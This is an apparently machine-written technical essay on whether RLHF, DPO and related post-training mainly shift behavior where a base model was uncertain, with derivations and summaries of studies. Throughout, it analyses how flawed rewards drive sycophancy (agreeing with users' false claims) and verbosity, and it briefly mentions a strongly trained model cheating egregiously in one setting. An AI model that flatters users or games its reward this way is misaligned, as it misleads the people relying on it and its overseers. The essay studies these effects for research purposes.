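# Does post-training change behavior mainly where the pretrained model is uncertain?

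## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Developers build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text over trillions of words from web pages, books and code. The result is called the base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes behavior. It turns a program that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

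Some researchers hold that preference optimization, the part of post-training that pushes a model toward responses people like, mostly changes behavior where the pretrained model was uncertain and leaves its confident behavior alone. The rewards developers use are imperfect, but if they change behavior only where the pretrained model was uncertain, a model with fewer uncertainties should be harder to corrupt.

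### What each stage does to the probabilities

A language model reads a text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Repeatedly drawing a token and appending it to the text produces a continuation, whose probability is the product of its token probabilities. A base model therefore implicitly assigns a probability to every reply to a prompt, including rude and wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares a base model's output with a post-trained model's. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

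Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. Developers collect example responses and train the model to raise the probability of each token in them, however low that probability was in the base model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to predict these choices from the gap between the two scores. The predicted chance that raters prefer A to B is 1/(1+e^−(r_A−r_B)), where r is the score, so if A scores one point higher, raters are predicted to pick it about 73% of the time. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the language model's probabilities drift from those of a reference model, which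 is usually the model as it was after SFT. RLHF therefore modifies the SFT model, and SFT may already have resolved some of the base model's uncertainty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains on a fixed set of response pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters' preferences with a program that checks the result, for instance by checking the final answer to a math problem or running tests on code.

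A reward flaw is a systematic error in the reward. Lambert mentions two familiar results of such flaws in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject: models become wordy because longer responses score higher, and they tell users what they want to hear. The second is called sycophancy, which means agreement that the evidence does not support.

### Entropy, log-odds and lead

A model asked for the capital of Australia might give Canberra a probability of 99% and Sydney 1%. Asked which of two obscure rivers is longer, it might give each 50%. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is 0.08 bits for the capital question and 1 bit for the river question, which is the maximum for two options. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), put each probability on a scale where 50% is 0, 99% is 4.6 and 1% is −4.6. When there are only two answers, the log-odds of one are also its lead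 over the other, so Canberra leads Sydney by 4.6 and the rivers are tied at 0.

Now suppose that a flawed reward favors agreement with the user, that the user backs the wrong answer to both questions, and that training adds 1 to the log-odds of the user's answer. Call that addition the tilt. The probability of the wrong river rises from 50% to 73%, and that of Sydney from 1% to 2.7%. The tilt is the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from converting log-odds back to probability. A tilt of 5 raises the wrong river by 49 points, to 99.3%, and Sydney by 59 points, to 60%. The model's confident answer has then moved further than its undecided one, and it gets the capital wrong more often than right.

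### Three claims in one

The thesis combines three claims that need separate tests. The location claim is that post-training changes the probabilities of behaviors most where the base model was uncertain. The survival claim is that confident behavior survives post-training unchanged. The protection claim is that a model with more knowledge is therefore less vulnerable to flaws in the reward.

All three appear close together in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical analysis which concludes that the shift toward agreement nearly vanishes when the base model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user's stance. That last condition matters because a model can give Canberra a 99% probability of being Australia's capital when the question is neutral, but far less once the user has insisted on Sydney, and the reward acts on the lower probability.

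The location claim concerns averages, so it can hold while survival fails: undecided answers may move more on average even though one confident answer in ten reverses. Survival can hold while location fails if the reward does not favor any answer to the undecided questions and mainly raises the frequency of habits from 80% to 95%. Both can also hold without knowledge providing any protection. A model that knows the capital of Australia can still write any number of paragraphs about it, so this knowledge does not stop a reward that overvalues length from making the answer longer. Knowledge might also protect in a different way, for example because a better-informed model writes more responses that are both correct and pleasing, so that training can reinforce good responses even when the reward is flawed.

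### Undecided about what?

A pretrained model can be uncertain about a single token while being nearly certain of the answer. For example, the first word of a reply is often a toss-up between "The" and "It" even when the answer that follows is close to certain. In Lambert's example, post-training changed nearly everything about the form of the reply but didn't change the answer about who was president. A study that finds most changes at high-entropy tokens may therefore have found changes in wording rather than substance. But changes at single tokens can also be substantive. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave models a text in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip and breaks off before the result. The base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically assigned about 50% probability to each outcome. In one version of the test,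 the post-trained model assigned 88% to heads, which led to a task it tends to favor, and 1% to tails, which led to a request for help poisoning a city's water. Post-training had introduced a preference at a token where the base model was undecided, in a part of the dialogue that the training did not target.

The answer to a question is a different unit of analysis. To measure an answer's probability, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that express it, or sample many responses and count how often it appears.

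A base model can be nearly certain how to continue particular texts and still have no general disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests. For example, it may continue a hostile forum thread rudely and a librarian's transcript politely, with near certainty in each case. Marks and colleagues describe a strong form of this idea, in which fine-tuning works like conditioning, though they think this form is somewhat too strong for the evidence. In this account, the model has a probability distribution over who is writing, and training shifts that distribution. As a side effect, training can change factual answers about which the model was confident. In one case they cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states. The base model was surely confident about the number of states when the setting was modern. The training apparently made the model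 answer as a nineteenth-century speaker, which also changed the number it gave.

A model can also be confident and wrong. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts. Entropy fell slightly, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%. Average entropy per token is a loose proxy for confidence in a final answer, so this only suggests that the model became more confident as it became less accurate. It is enough to show that low entropy can't be used as a measure of knowledge. When a base model is confidently wrong, the wrong answer's lead over the alternatives works against a good reward, just as a correct answer's lead works against a bad one.

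### Where the idea comes from

The thesis descends from the superficial alignment hypothesis, introduced in the 2023 paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*. The paper produced a strong instruction-following model from 1,000 examples and proposed that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Supporters had cited how few examples, how few changed parameters or how simple a prompt it takes to adapt a model. Critics answered that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning. The 2026 paper instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches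 a given score when it has access to the model. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough.

This makes the hypothesis measurable, but it also shows how much it differs from the claims above. An adaptation can contain very little information and still overturn confident answers. "Always agree with the user", for example, is a very short program. There is also evidence against the part of the hypothesis about formats. *Represented but misread* (2026) intervened on the internals of models at different stages of training. It found that post-training altered weights in early layers and changed how the models use a text when processing a question about it, with real effects on the quality of their judgments. The models' representation of the text itself fitted the hypothesis better.

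In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert defends a related but broader claim, the elicitation theory, which holds that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors already latent in the base model. Lambert compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis that a team spends the season improving. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average score of its small OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by redoing post-training while leaving most of pretraining unchanged. Lambert thinks the 2023 hypothesis had the right intuition for the wrong reasons, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changes more than style. It gets base models to write out long reasoning and score higher on other tests. The usual objection is that post-training teaches skills directly, and training on up to 14.3 million examples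 from one mathematics dataset did bring gains. Lambert replies that most such gains come early and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts far exceeds them, but grants that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

Elicitation is distinct from the location claim, though people sometimes conflate them. Amplifying a rare behavior displaces common ones. In an experiment by Clay and colleagues, Qwen2-7B produced a certain film quotation 3.5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 99.9% after. This is elicitation by any standard, and it is a shift of about 10 in log-odds. (The other 96.5% may have been spread across many responses, so the model may not have been confident in any one of them.) More generally, according to Li and Liu (2026) in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*,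 a rare response overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, scaled by the strength of optimization, outweighs its initial disadvantage.

Another position, from 2026, is that the answer depends on how strongly developers train the model. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an informal essay, uses the example of a model that has learned to predict three characters, rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. SFT shifts weight from Larry toward the other two, and weak reinforcement learning may have much the same effect. Strong reinforcement learning favors whatever earns reward, whether or not any of the three would do it. As evidence, the essay cites the fact that a model's written reasoning can become less readable under strong enough training. *RL creates split personas* adds that a heavily trained model adopts whichever persona earns reward in a given context, which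 would explain why a model cheats egregiously in one setting and behaves well in another. Neither essay reports new experiments. Marks and colleagues lean toward the elicitation view but also expect it to weaken as post-training increases.

Experiments show that training can take a model beyond what it readily produced before. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for correct final answers, its score on one competition problem rose from 4% to 10%. With partial credit for intermediate steps, it reached 92%. The structure of the reward matters as well as its strength. Yuan et al. (2026), in *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills it had only practiced separately.

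### What would count against each version

The view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing tendencies fails if training produces behavior that the base model cannot reach in any feasible number of attempts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes comparing the base and trained models' success on one try and on many. If the trained model does better on the first try but the base model matches it given many tries, training amplified behavior the base model already had. Training created new behavior if the trained model also succeeds where the base model failed in many tries. Because finite sampling cannot separate an absent behavior from a very rare one, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a small model trained from scratch on a formal grammar, where researchers can check every step. Finding new behavior would still leave open whether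 post-training acts mainly where the pretrained model is uncertain, since the new behavior may appear exactly there.

A test of the location claim sorts tokens, answers or dispositions by how uncertain the reference model was about them and measures how much their probabilities changed. The claim fails if probabilities shift as much in the confident cases as in the uncertain ones. Passing is weak evidence for any stronger claim, because a modest, equal shift in log-odds everywhere would produce the same pattern. Showing that training also changes log-odds more where the model was uncertain requires comparing the log-odds directly.

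Testing whether confident behavior survives post-training requires a reward that opposes that behavior. Most confident behavior survives ordinary post-training simply because raters don't prefer an alternative. It would count against the claim if an answer the pretrained model gives with, say, 95% probability reversed under an opposing reward at the strength developers actually use. A reversal under extreme pressure would show little, since a strong enough reward can overturn any finite lead. The bird-name case is evidence against survival under SFT, but it doesn't test preference optimization.

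The protection claim fails if, under the same flawed reward, a better-informed model learns the flawed behavior as readily as a worse-informed one. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways. Comparing questions within a single model avoids that problem, but the facts a model knows best are often the facts raters know best. The reward may therefore be less flawed on those questions, and the model could look resistant where the reward had not pushed it toward error.

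## What the mathematics of preference optimization predicts

The objective behind RLHF has an exact solution, so we can partly calculate how far a flawed reward can move a confident answer. The reference model gives a response y probability P(y), the trained model gives it probability Q(y), and its reward is r(y). RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P. This divergence is the average of ln(Q(y)/P(y)) over responses drawn from the trained model. It is zero when Q and P are identical and positive otherwise.

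### The optimum

Let s stand for 1/β, so that a larger s means stronger optimization. Dividing the objective by β doesn't change which Q is best, and it lets the reward and the penalty merge into one logarithm:

s × (average reward) − KL(Q‖P) = −Σ Q(y) ln[ Q(y) / (P(y)·e^(s·r(y))) ]

The terms P(y)·e^(s·r(y)) don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z and define a target distribution T:

T(y) = P(y)·e^(s·r(y)) / Z

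The objective then equals ln Z − KL(Q‖T). Z doesn't depend on Q, and the divergence is smallest only when Q equals T, so T is the unique optimum. T gives each response its reference probability times an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this standard result to recast RLHF as imitation of the target T.

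Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities. If response A scores 0.2 higher than response B and β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e², about 7.4, whether A began at 90% or at one in a million. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*). If two equally rewarded answers were equally likely before training, they should therefore remain so, however strong the optimization.

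### From single responses to behaviors

Shapira and colleagues apply this solution to behaviors, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. They show in Theorem 1 that the average of any bounded measure of behavior changes by the measure's covariance with e^(s·r) under the reference model, divided by Z. Training therefore increases a behavior exactly when the behavior tends to occur in responses with a large e^(s·r).

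For a yes/no behavior this simplifies. Let p be the total reference probability of the responses that show the behavior and q the total after training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(s·r) over those responses and m₀ its average over the rest. Then q = p·m₁/Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀, and subtracting p gives their Corollary 2:

q − p = p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength s, which inverts the usual convention, so a large β in their paper means strong optimization rather than a strong penalty. Their "base policy" is the reference model, not the base model.

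The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for a behavior at 50% and 0.0099 for one at 1%. They infer from this that a confident model hardly shifts toward agreement, which is right under weak optimization. When s is small, e^(s·r) is roughly 1 + s·r and Z is roughly 1, so the shift is about s·p(1−p) times the difference in average reward. For the same difference, a 1% behavior shifts about 1/25 as much as a 50% one.

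Under strong optimization the inference runs into trouble, because Z also contains p. Dividing q by 1−q removes Z altogether:

q/(1−q) = p/(1−p) × m₁/m₀

So the optimum adds ln(m₁/m₀) to the log-odds of the behavior. This is the tilt, and its formula does not include p. If every response showing the behavior scores higher by the same amount Δ than every response without it, the tilt is Δ/β. Dymetman derives the same formula for rewards of 0 or 1. Reaching a 90% success rate requires a tilt of 4.4 from a starting rate of 10%, 2.2 from 50%, and zero from 90%.

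| Probability before training | After a tilt of 1 | After a tilt of 3 | After a tilt of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 51% | 95.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 29% |

With a tilt of 1, the undecided behavior gains more than the 1% behavior, but with a tilt of 6, the undecided behavior gains 50 percentage points and the 1% behavior gains 79. The factor p(1−p) is still 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%, but (m₁ − m₀)/Z is 40 times larger, because responses with large exponentiated rewards are rarer under the reference model and so add less to Z.

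A tilt of a given size raises a behavior's probability most when the starting log-odds equal minus half the tilt. This is because the curve that converts log-odds into probability is steepest at zero and symmetrical around it, so a shift has the largest effect when it is centered on zero. With a tilt of 1, the behavior that gains most goes from 38% to 62%. With a tilt of 6, it goes from 4.7% to 95.3%, and with a tilt of 10, from 0.7% to 99.3%. Strong optimization therefore produces the largest changes in probability for behavior that was very unlikely under the reference model.

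This narrows the inference but doesn't refute it. For any given tilt, the shift is close to zero if the behavior's starting probability is low enough, but that probability may have to be very low. With a tilt of 6, the shift stays under one percentage point only if the behavior started below about 0.0025%, or one response in 40,000. Similarly, a correct answer stays more likely than the answer that the reward favors as long as its initial lead exceeds the tilt. To give the correct answer 95% of the time after a tilt of 6, a model must give it 99.987% of the time before.

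The KL penalty does not protect confident behavior, even though reversing such behavior takes the model further from the reference. By Dymetman's formula, moving a behavior from 1% to 80% requires 3.2 units of divergence, while moving one from 50% to 99.8% requires 0.7. The optimum already accounts for the larger divergence, and the larger gain in reward outweighs it. Fixing the total divergence across all prompts instead of fixing β doesn't change this, because the best allocation of that total applies the same s to every prompt and so produces the same tilts.

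The size of a tilt depends on the reward gap and on β, which both vary across developers. The film quotation in Clay and colleagues' experiment moved by about 10, so reinforcement learning can produce tilts well above 6 for at least some behaviors. Dymetman also notes that some recent work on reasoning models advocates dropping the KL penalty entirely. Without the penalty, s is infinite and no finite lead survives at the optimum. A confident behavior that receives less reward than its alternative can then persist only if training stops early or cannot reach the optimum.

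### What the model knows can change the tilt itself

The tilt doesn't depend on p, but it does depend on m₁ and m₀, which are averages over the model's own responses, so knowledge can matter in a second way. A better-informed model may support its corrections with better evidence, which raises their reward and lowers the tilt toward agreement. It may also defend the user's mistake more persuasively, which raises the tilt. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger.

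The exponential also gives great weight to rare responses with very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of the shift can therefore depend on the strength of optimization. Suppose that every correction scores 0, 99% of agreeing responses score −1, and the remaining 1% score +5. On average, agreement scores well below correction. At s = 0.5 the tilt is −0.3, so training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. At s = 1 the tilt is +0.6 and at s = 2 it is +5.4, so training makes the model more sycophantic, even though a comparison of average scores would suggest the opposite.

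### Selecting the best of N responses

A reward model can also steer behavior without any training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues, which has the same form as their first, the change in a behavior equals N times the covariance between that behavior and the reward's quantile raised to the power N−1. This formula describes the procedure exactly, whereas the one for RLHF describes an ideal that training only approximates. In their experiments, agreement rose with N on prompts where the reward favored it and fell on the others, which matches the direction the formula predicts.

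If a behavior always earns a higher reward than its absence, selection returns it whenever at least one of the N responses shows it. This happens with probability 1−(1−p)^N, where p is the probability that a single response shows the behavior. For a behavior with p = 1%, this is 4% at N = 4, 15% at N = 16, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. For p = 5%, it is already 96% at N = 64. A model that answers correctly 99 times in 100 will therefore give the wrong answer almost half the time if the response is selected from 64 attempts using a flawed reward that always favors the wrong answer.

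Unlike RLHF, best-of-N can only select among responses that the model wrote, which favors the protection claim. However distorted the reward is, the final probability of a behavior can't exceed N times its original probability, p. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses stays below 0.64% at N = 64. Pushing a confident model into error this way requires on the order of 1/p attempts, each of which takes computing time.

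### Why training may stop short of the optimum

In practice, RLHF approaches its optimum in small steps whose size depends on p. The usual algorithms, policy-gradient methods, raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to how far its reward is above or below a baseline, often the average reward. Because these methods update only on sampled responses, they cannot reinforce a response the model never writes.

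The simplest example is a two-action softmax, a model with two possible responses and one parameter θ, the log-odds of the rewarded response. If p is the probability of that response, the average reward is p times the reward gap Δ, plus a constant. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1−p) times that increase, so the gradient is Δ·p(1−p), and gradient ascent changes θ at a rate proportional to p(1−p). Multiplying by p(1−p) again gives the change in p, so p changes at a rate proportional to [p(1−p)]². This factor is 0.0625 when p is 50% and 0.000098 when p is 1%, so p changes about 640 times more slowly at 1%.

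Adding the KL penalty changes the rate at which θ moves to p(1−p)[Δ − β(θ−θ₀)], where θ₀ is the starting value. This rate reaches zero at θ₀ + Δ/β, so the optimum is still the same constant shift in log-odds. Starting confidence affects only how long training takes to get there, but the delay can be very long. Without the penalty, by the time a behavior that started at 50% has reached 95%, one that started at 1% has reached only 1.3%. The same shift in log-odds would have put it at 16%. The time needed to bring a rare behavior up to 50% is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. Since developers rarely train models to convergence, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note, these delays can determine what a finished model does. They also give a reason, absent at the optimum, for log-odds themselves to move more where the model was undecided.

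Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved a more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). For a given prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation over the model's own responses. The constant depends on the response length and the network. If nearly all the responses the model is likely to write earn the same reward, the gradient almost vanishes, even when that reward is poor. The paper gives attempts to reverse an existing behavior as one example.

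Their controlled experiments come close to testing such a reversal. They first trained small networks on classification datasets so that each network spread its probability over several labels for every example. They then rewarded a single label per example. Reinforcement learning soon found the rewarded label when it was one of the example's original labels, but otherwise failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time. The researchers computed exact gradients, so unlucky sampling could not have caused the failure. SFT on the same labels quickly reached the maximum reward in both cases. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the variance of the reward, while the time SFT needs grows only with the logarithm of that quantity.

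The pattern also appeared in language models, though small ones by current standards. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward deviation and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under SFT. The Adam optimizer did not help, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with vanishing gradients still contribute almost nothing to that gradient. Raising the learning rate and sampling more randomly didn't help either. But a preliminary round of SFT raised the final training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the examples was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

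Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses can raise a behavior's probability from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, and reinforcement learning can then make the behavior dominant. The base model's confidence does little to prevent this if SFT has already reduced that confidence.

Training slows when reward varies little across a model's responses, and confidence in an answer causes this only when the reward depends on the answer rather than its phrasing. Razin and colleagues doubt that near-certainty itself is a common cause of vanishing gradients, because language models seldom give nearly all their probability to one response. If some phrasings of an answer score higher than others, the gradient is strong even when the model is confident in the answer, and training changes the phrasing. Conversely, a model may spread its probability evenly among answers that all earn the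 same reward, and then the reward provides no training signal.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the result to reward models learned from preferences. They proved that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows as the average variance of the reward shrinks, however accurate the reward model is. They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia against several reward models. After one pass through the data, the variance of the reward had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training, and 0.83 with the increase in the "true" reward, which they approximated with a stronger reward model. Pythia improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward that gave its likely responses similar scores than with less accurate rewards that gave them widely different scores. By the same logic, a model will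 quickly learn from a flaw in the reward that gives its common responses very different scores, but may hardly change in response to a flaw that affects only responses it almost never writes.

### How normalized rewards weaken the effect

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), widely used for RLVR, partly counteracts these delays. It has the model write a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the resulting weights. When 1% of responses earn the reward, each rewarded response gets a weight of about +10 and each of the others about −0.1.

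Davis and Recht (2025) compare such rules in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and show that, when rewards are 0 or 1, each rule amounts to gradient ascent on an increasing function of the success probability p. The function is p itself for the plain policy gradient, close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO, and close to ln p for rejection sampling, which trains only on rewarded responses. If GRPO divided by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation, its function would be approximately the log-odds. In the two-response example, the log-odds change at a rate equal to the slope of the rule's function times p(1−p).

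| Training rule | Speed of the log-odds | Speed at 50% divided by speed at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p(1−p) | 25 |
| GRPO, very large groups | √(p(1−p)) | 5 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | average over possible groups | 18 |
| Division by the variance | the same for every p | 1 |
| Rejection sampling or SFT | 1−p | 0.5 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact formula behind the row for groups of eight. If k of G responses earn the reward, the update is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G, which is zero when all responses earn it or none do. If each response earns the reward with probability p, the probability of such a "silent" group is p^G + (1−p)^G. For a behavior at 1%, 92% of groups of eight are silent, so there is rarely a nonzero update for normalization to scale. In terms of probability, normalization cuts the disadvantage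 of a 1% behavior from a factor of 640 to about 127 with very large groups, but only to about 450 with groups of eight.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces silent groups with new ones. If the replacements come from the same prompt, then by my calculation from the formula, updates for a 1% behavior are on average only 1.4 times smaller than those for a 50% behavior. However, DAPO has to sample about 13 groups to get each usable one for the 1% behavior.

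In a simulation, Bay and Yearick gave each of 6,000 prompts its own parameter and took the starting success rates from a real language model's results on mathematics problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached a success rate of 99% with normalization and 88% without.

These calculations assume rewards of 0 or 1. A learned reward model almost always gives the responses in a group at least slightly different scores, so almost every group affects training. When the differences are small, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that this magnification is harmful when the scores are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses. If a model gives the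 same answer to a question all eight times, the responses can differ only in things like wording, length and tone, so those are the differences that normalization magnifies.

DPO avoids the sampling problem in another way, by using response pairs fixed in advance. In the two-response example, its first update adds the same amount to the log-odds at every p, but this doesn't determine whether the loss will fall far enough for the model to favor the other response.

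### Departures in the other direction

Real training can also change behavior that the optimum would leave unchanged. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens and earns a reward when the first and last match. Nine sequences qualify, and the ideal solution keeps their original proportions. But the model could not represent that solution, because its choice of last token could depend only on the middle one. At s = 10 it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. Training had made the model strongly favor one of several equally rewarded sequences, though the reference model was undecided among them. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for large models, which also cannot represent every target exactly.

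The most serious objection to relying on small gradients is that a language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each prompt. Suppose that half the prompts start with a 50% chance of agreement and half with a 1% chance, and that training adjusts a single parameter for general readiness to agree, which adds the same amount to the log-odds on every prompt. The undecided prompts supply nearly all of the gradient, but agreement rises on the confident ones too. When it reaches 95% on the undecided prompts, it reaches 16% on the confident ones, compared with 1.3% if each prompt had its own parameter.

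Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) compared the internal features of unrelated texts within each of two language models and found average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. With features this similar, part of each update also raises the probability of the rewarded tokens in other contexts. How much a flaw in the reward spreads from questions where the model is undecided to ones where it is confident depends on whether the model learns separate answers or a general habit. The equations don't determine which it learns.

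## Training experiments: can preference data reverse what a model favors?

At its optimum, preference optimization reverses any lead smaller than the tilt, but real training may not reach that optimum. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of responses where a model assigned a higher probability to the response that raters rejected than to the one they preferred. DPO trains directly on such pairs, so one would expect it to correct the order of most of them.

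### Few wrong rankings change

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, three times each, on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies to the same conversation. Each model went through SFT and then DPO. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

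In the Pythia run the paper details, training loss fell steadily. But when held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked in the wrong order. It had mostly widened the margin in pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially with further training, but only long after the model had begun to overfit.

DPO also barely changes ranking accuracy in released models. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes per pair, Tülu 2 7B ranked 53.2% of pairs correctly before DPO and 53.4% after, with probabilities adjusted for length. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly optimized version would rank between 87% and 100% correctly, depending on β.

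Their Theorem 4.1 helps explain the gap. DPO's loss on a pair is −ln σ(β × gain), where σ(x) is 1/(1+e^−x) and the gain is how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen, relative to that of the rejected one, since the reference model. Before training the gain is zero, so the loss is 0.693 on every pair, whichever response the model favors. If the rejected response starts with a lead of c in log-probability, the order becomes correct once the gain reaches c. Equivalently, as the theorem states, the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at or below −ln σ(βc).

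The table shows the results for β = 0.1. The last two columns come from the same formula, assuming each pair has its own parameter.

| Lead of the rejected response | Loss at which the order changes | Gradient at that point, relative to the start | Training time, relative to a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 95% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 54% | 13 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 24% | 41 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 743 |

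The theorem is only algebra, but it matters in practice because the gradient shrinks as the gain grows, whether or not the pair is in the correct order. If every pair gained 10, the average loss would fall by more than half, but any pair in which the rejected response had led by more than 10 would still be in the wrong order. A developer who stops training when held-out loss reaches its minimum will therefore leave the rejected response ahead in most pairs where it started with a large lead.

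### What a wrong ranking means

This result does not prove that confident behavior survives DPO. Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of two whole responses, each a product of hundreds of token probabilities, and the model may never write either response. A lead of 50 between two long responses can come from small differences at many tokens and need not reflect a strong preference for either one.

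Length alone can decide which response a model ranks higher, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and raters usually prefer the longer response. On the training split of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Chen and colleagues also used, Llama 2 7B ranked 35% of pairs correctly by total probability and 58% when probability was adjusted for length. The paper notes that the pairs in which the model most strongly favored the wrong response were substantially longer than the easy pairs.

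Ranking accuracy also doesn't reliably track the quality of what a model writes. Early in Pythia's DPO training, it rose together with the win rate, which is how often a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the model's responses to a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. So the experiment shows that ordinary DPO changes the relative probabilities of long responses only a little compared with the initial gaps between them, but not whether a model that gives an answer 95% of the time would still do so after DPO.

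### When the optimum keeps the wrong order

More training may not correct every ranking, because even the optimal RLHF policy can favor a rejected response over the preferred one. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF's optimum shifts the log-probability gap by 10 toward the preferred response, so a rejected response that starts with a lead of 12 still leads by 2. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that DPO behaves differently. Its loss keeps falling as the preferred response gains on the rejected one, so the gradient still favors the preferred response after a gain of 10, though ever more weakly. They conclude that the two methods pursue the same objective only if no rejected response starts with a lead larger than the reward gap divided by β.

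The difference comes at least as much from the labels as from the reference model. If each pair of responses has only one recorded choice, the preferred response looks certain to win, and DPO has no finite optimum. Chen and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the data contain the true share of raters on each side. If 75% of raters prefer a response and β is 0.1, that optimum raises the response's log-odds over the other by about 11 from the reference model's value, even if the model still favors the other response.

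Yang and colleagues estimated that 45.5% of the pairs in a common preference dataset violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The leads had a standard deviation of 47, while the average shift that the reward justified was 0.2. That shift looks too small, because it implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which on the usual scale means that raters choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. But a more realistic shift wouldn't change the estimate much. If 75% of raters agreed on every pair and the leads were roughly normally distributed, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition.

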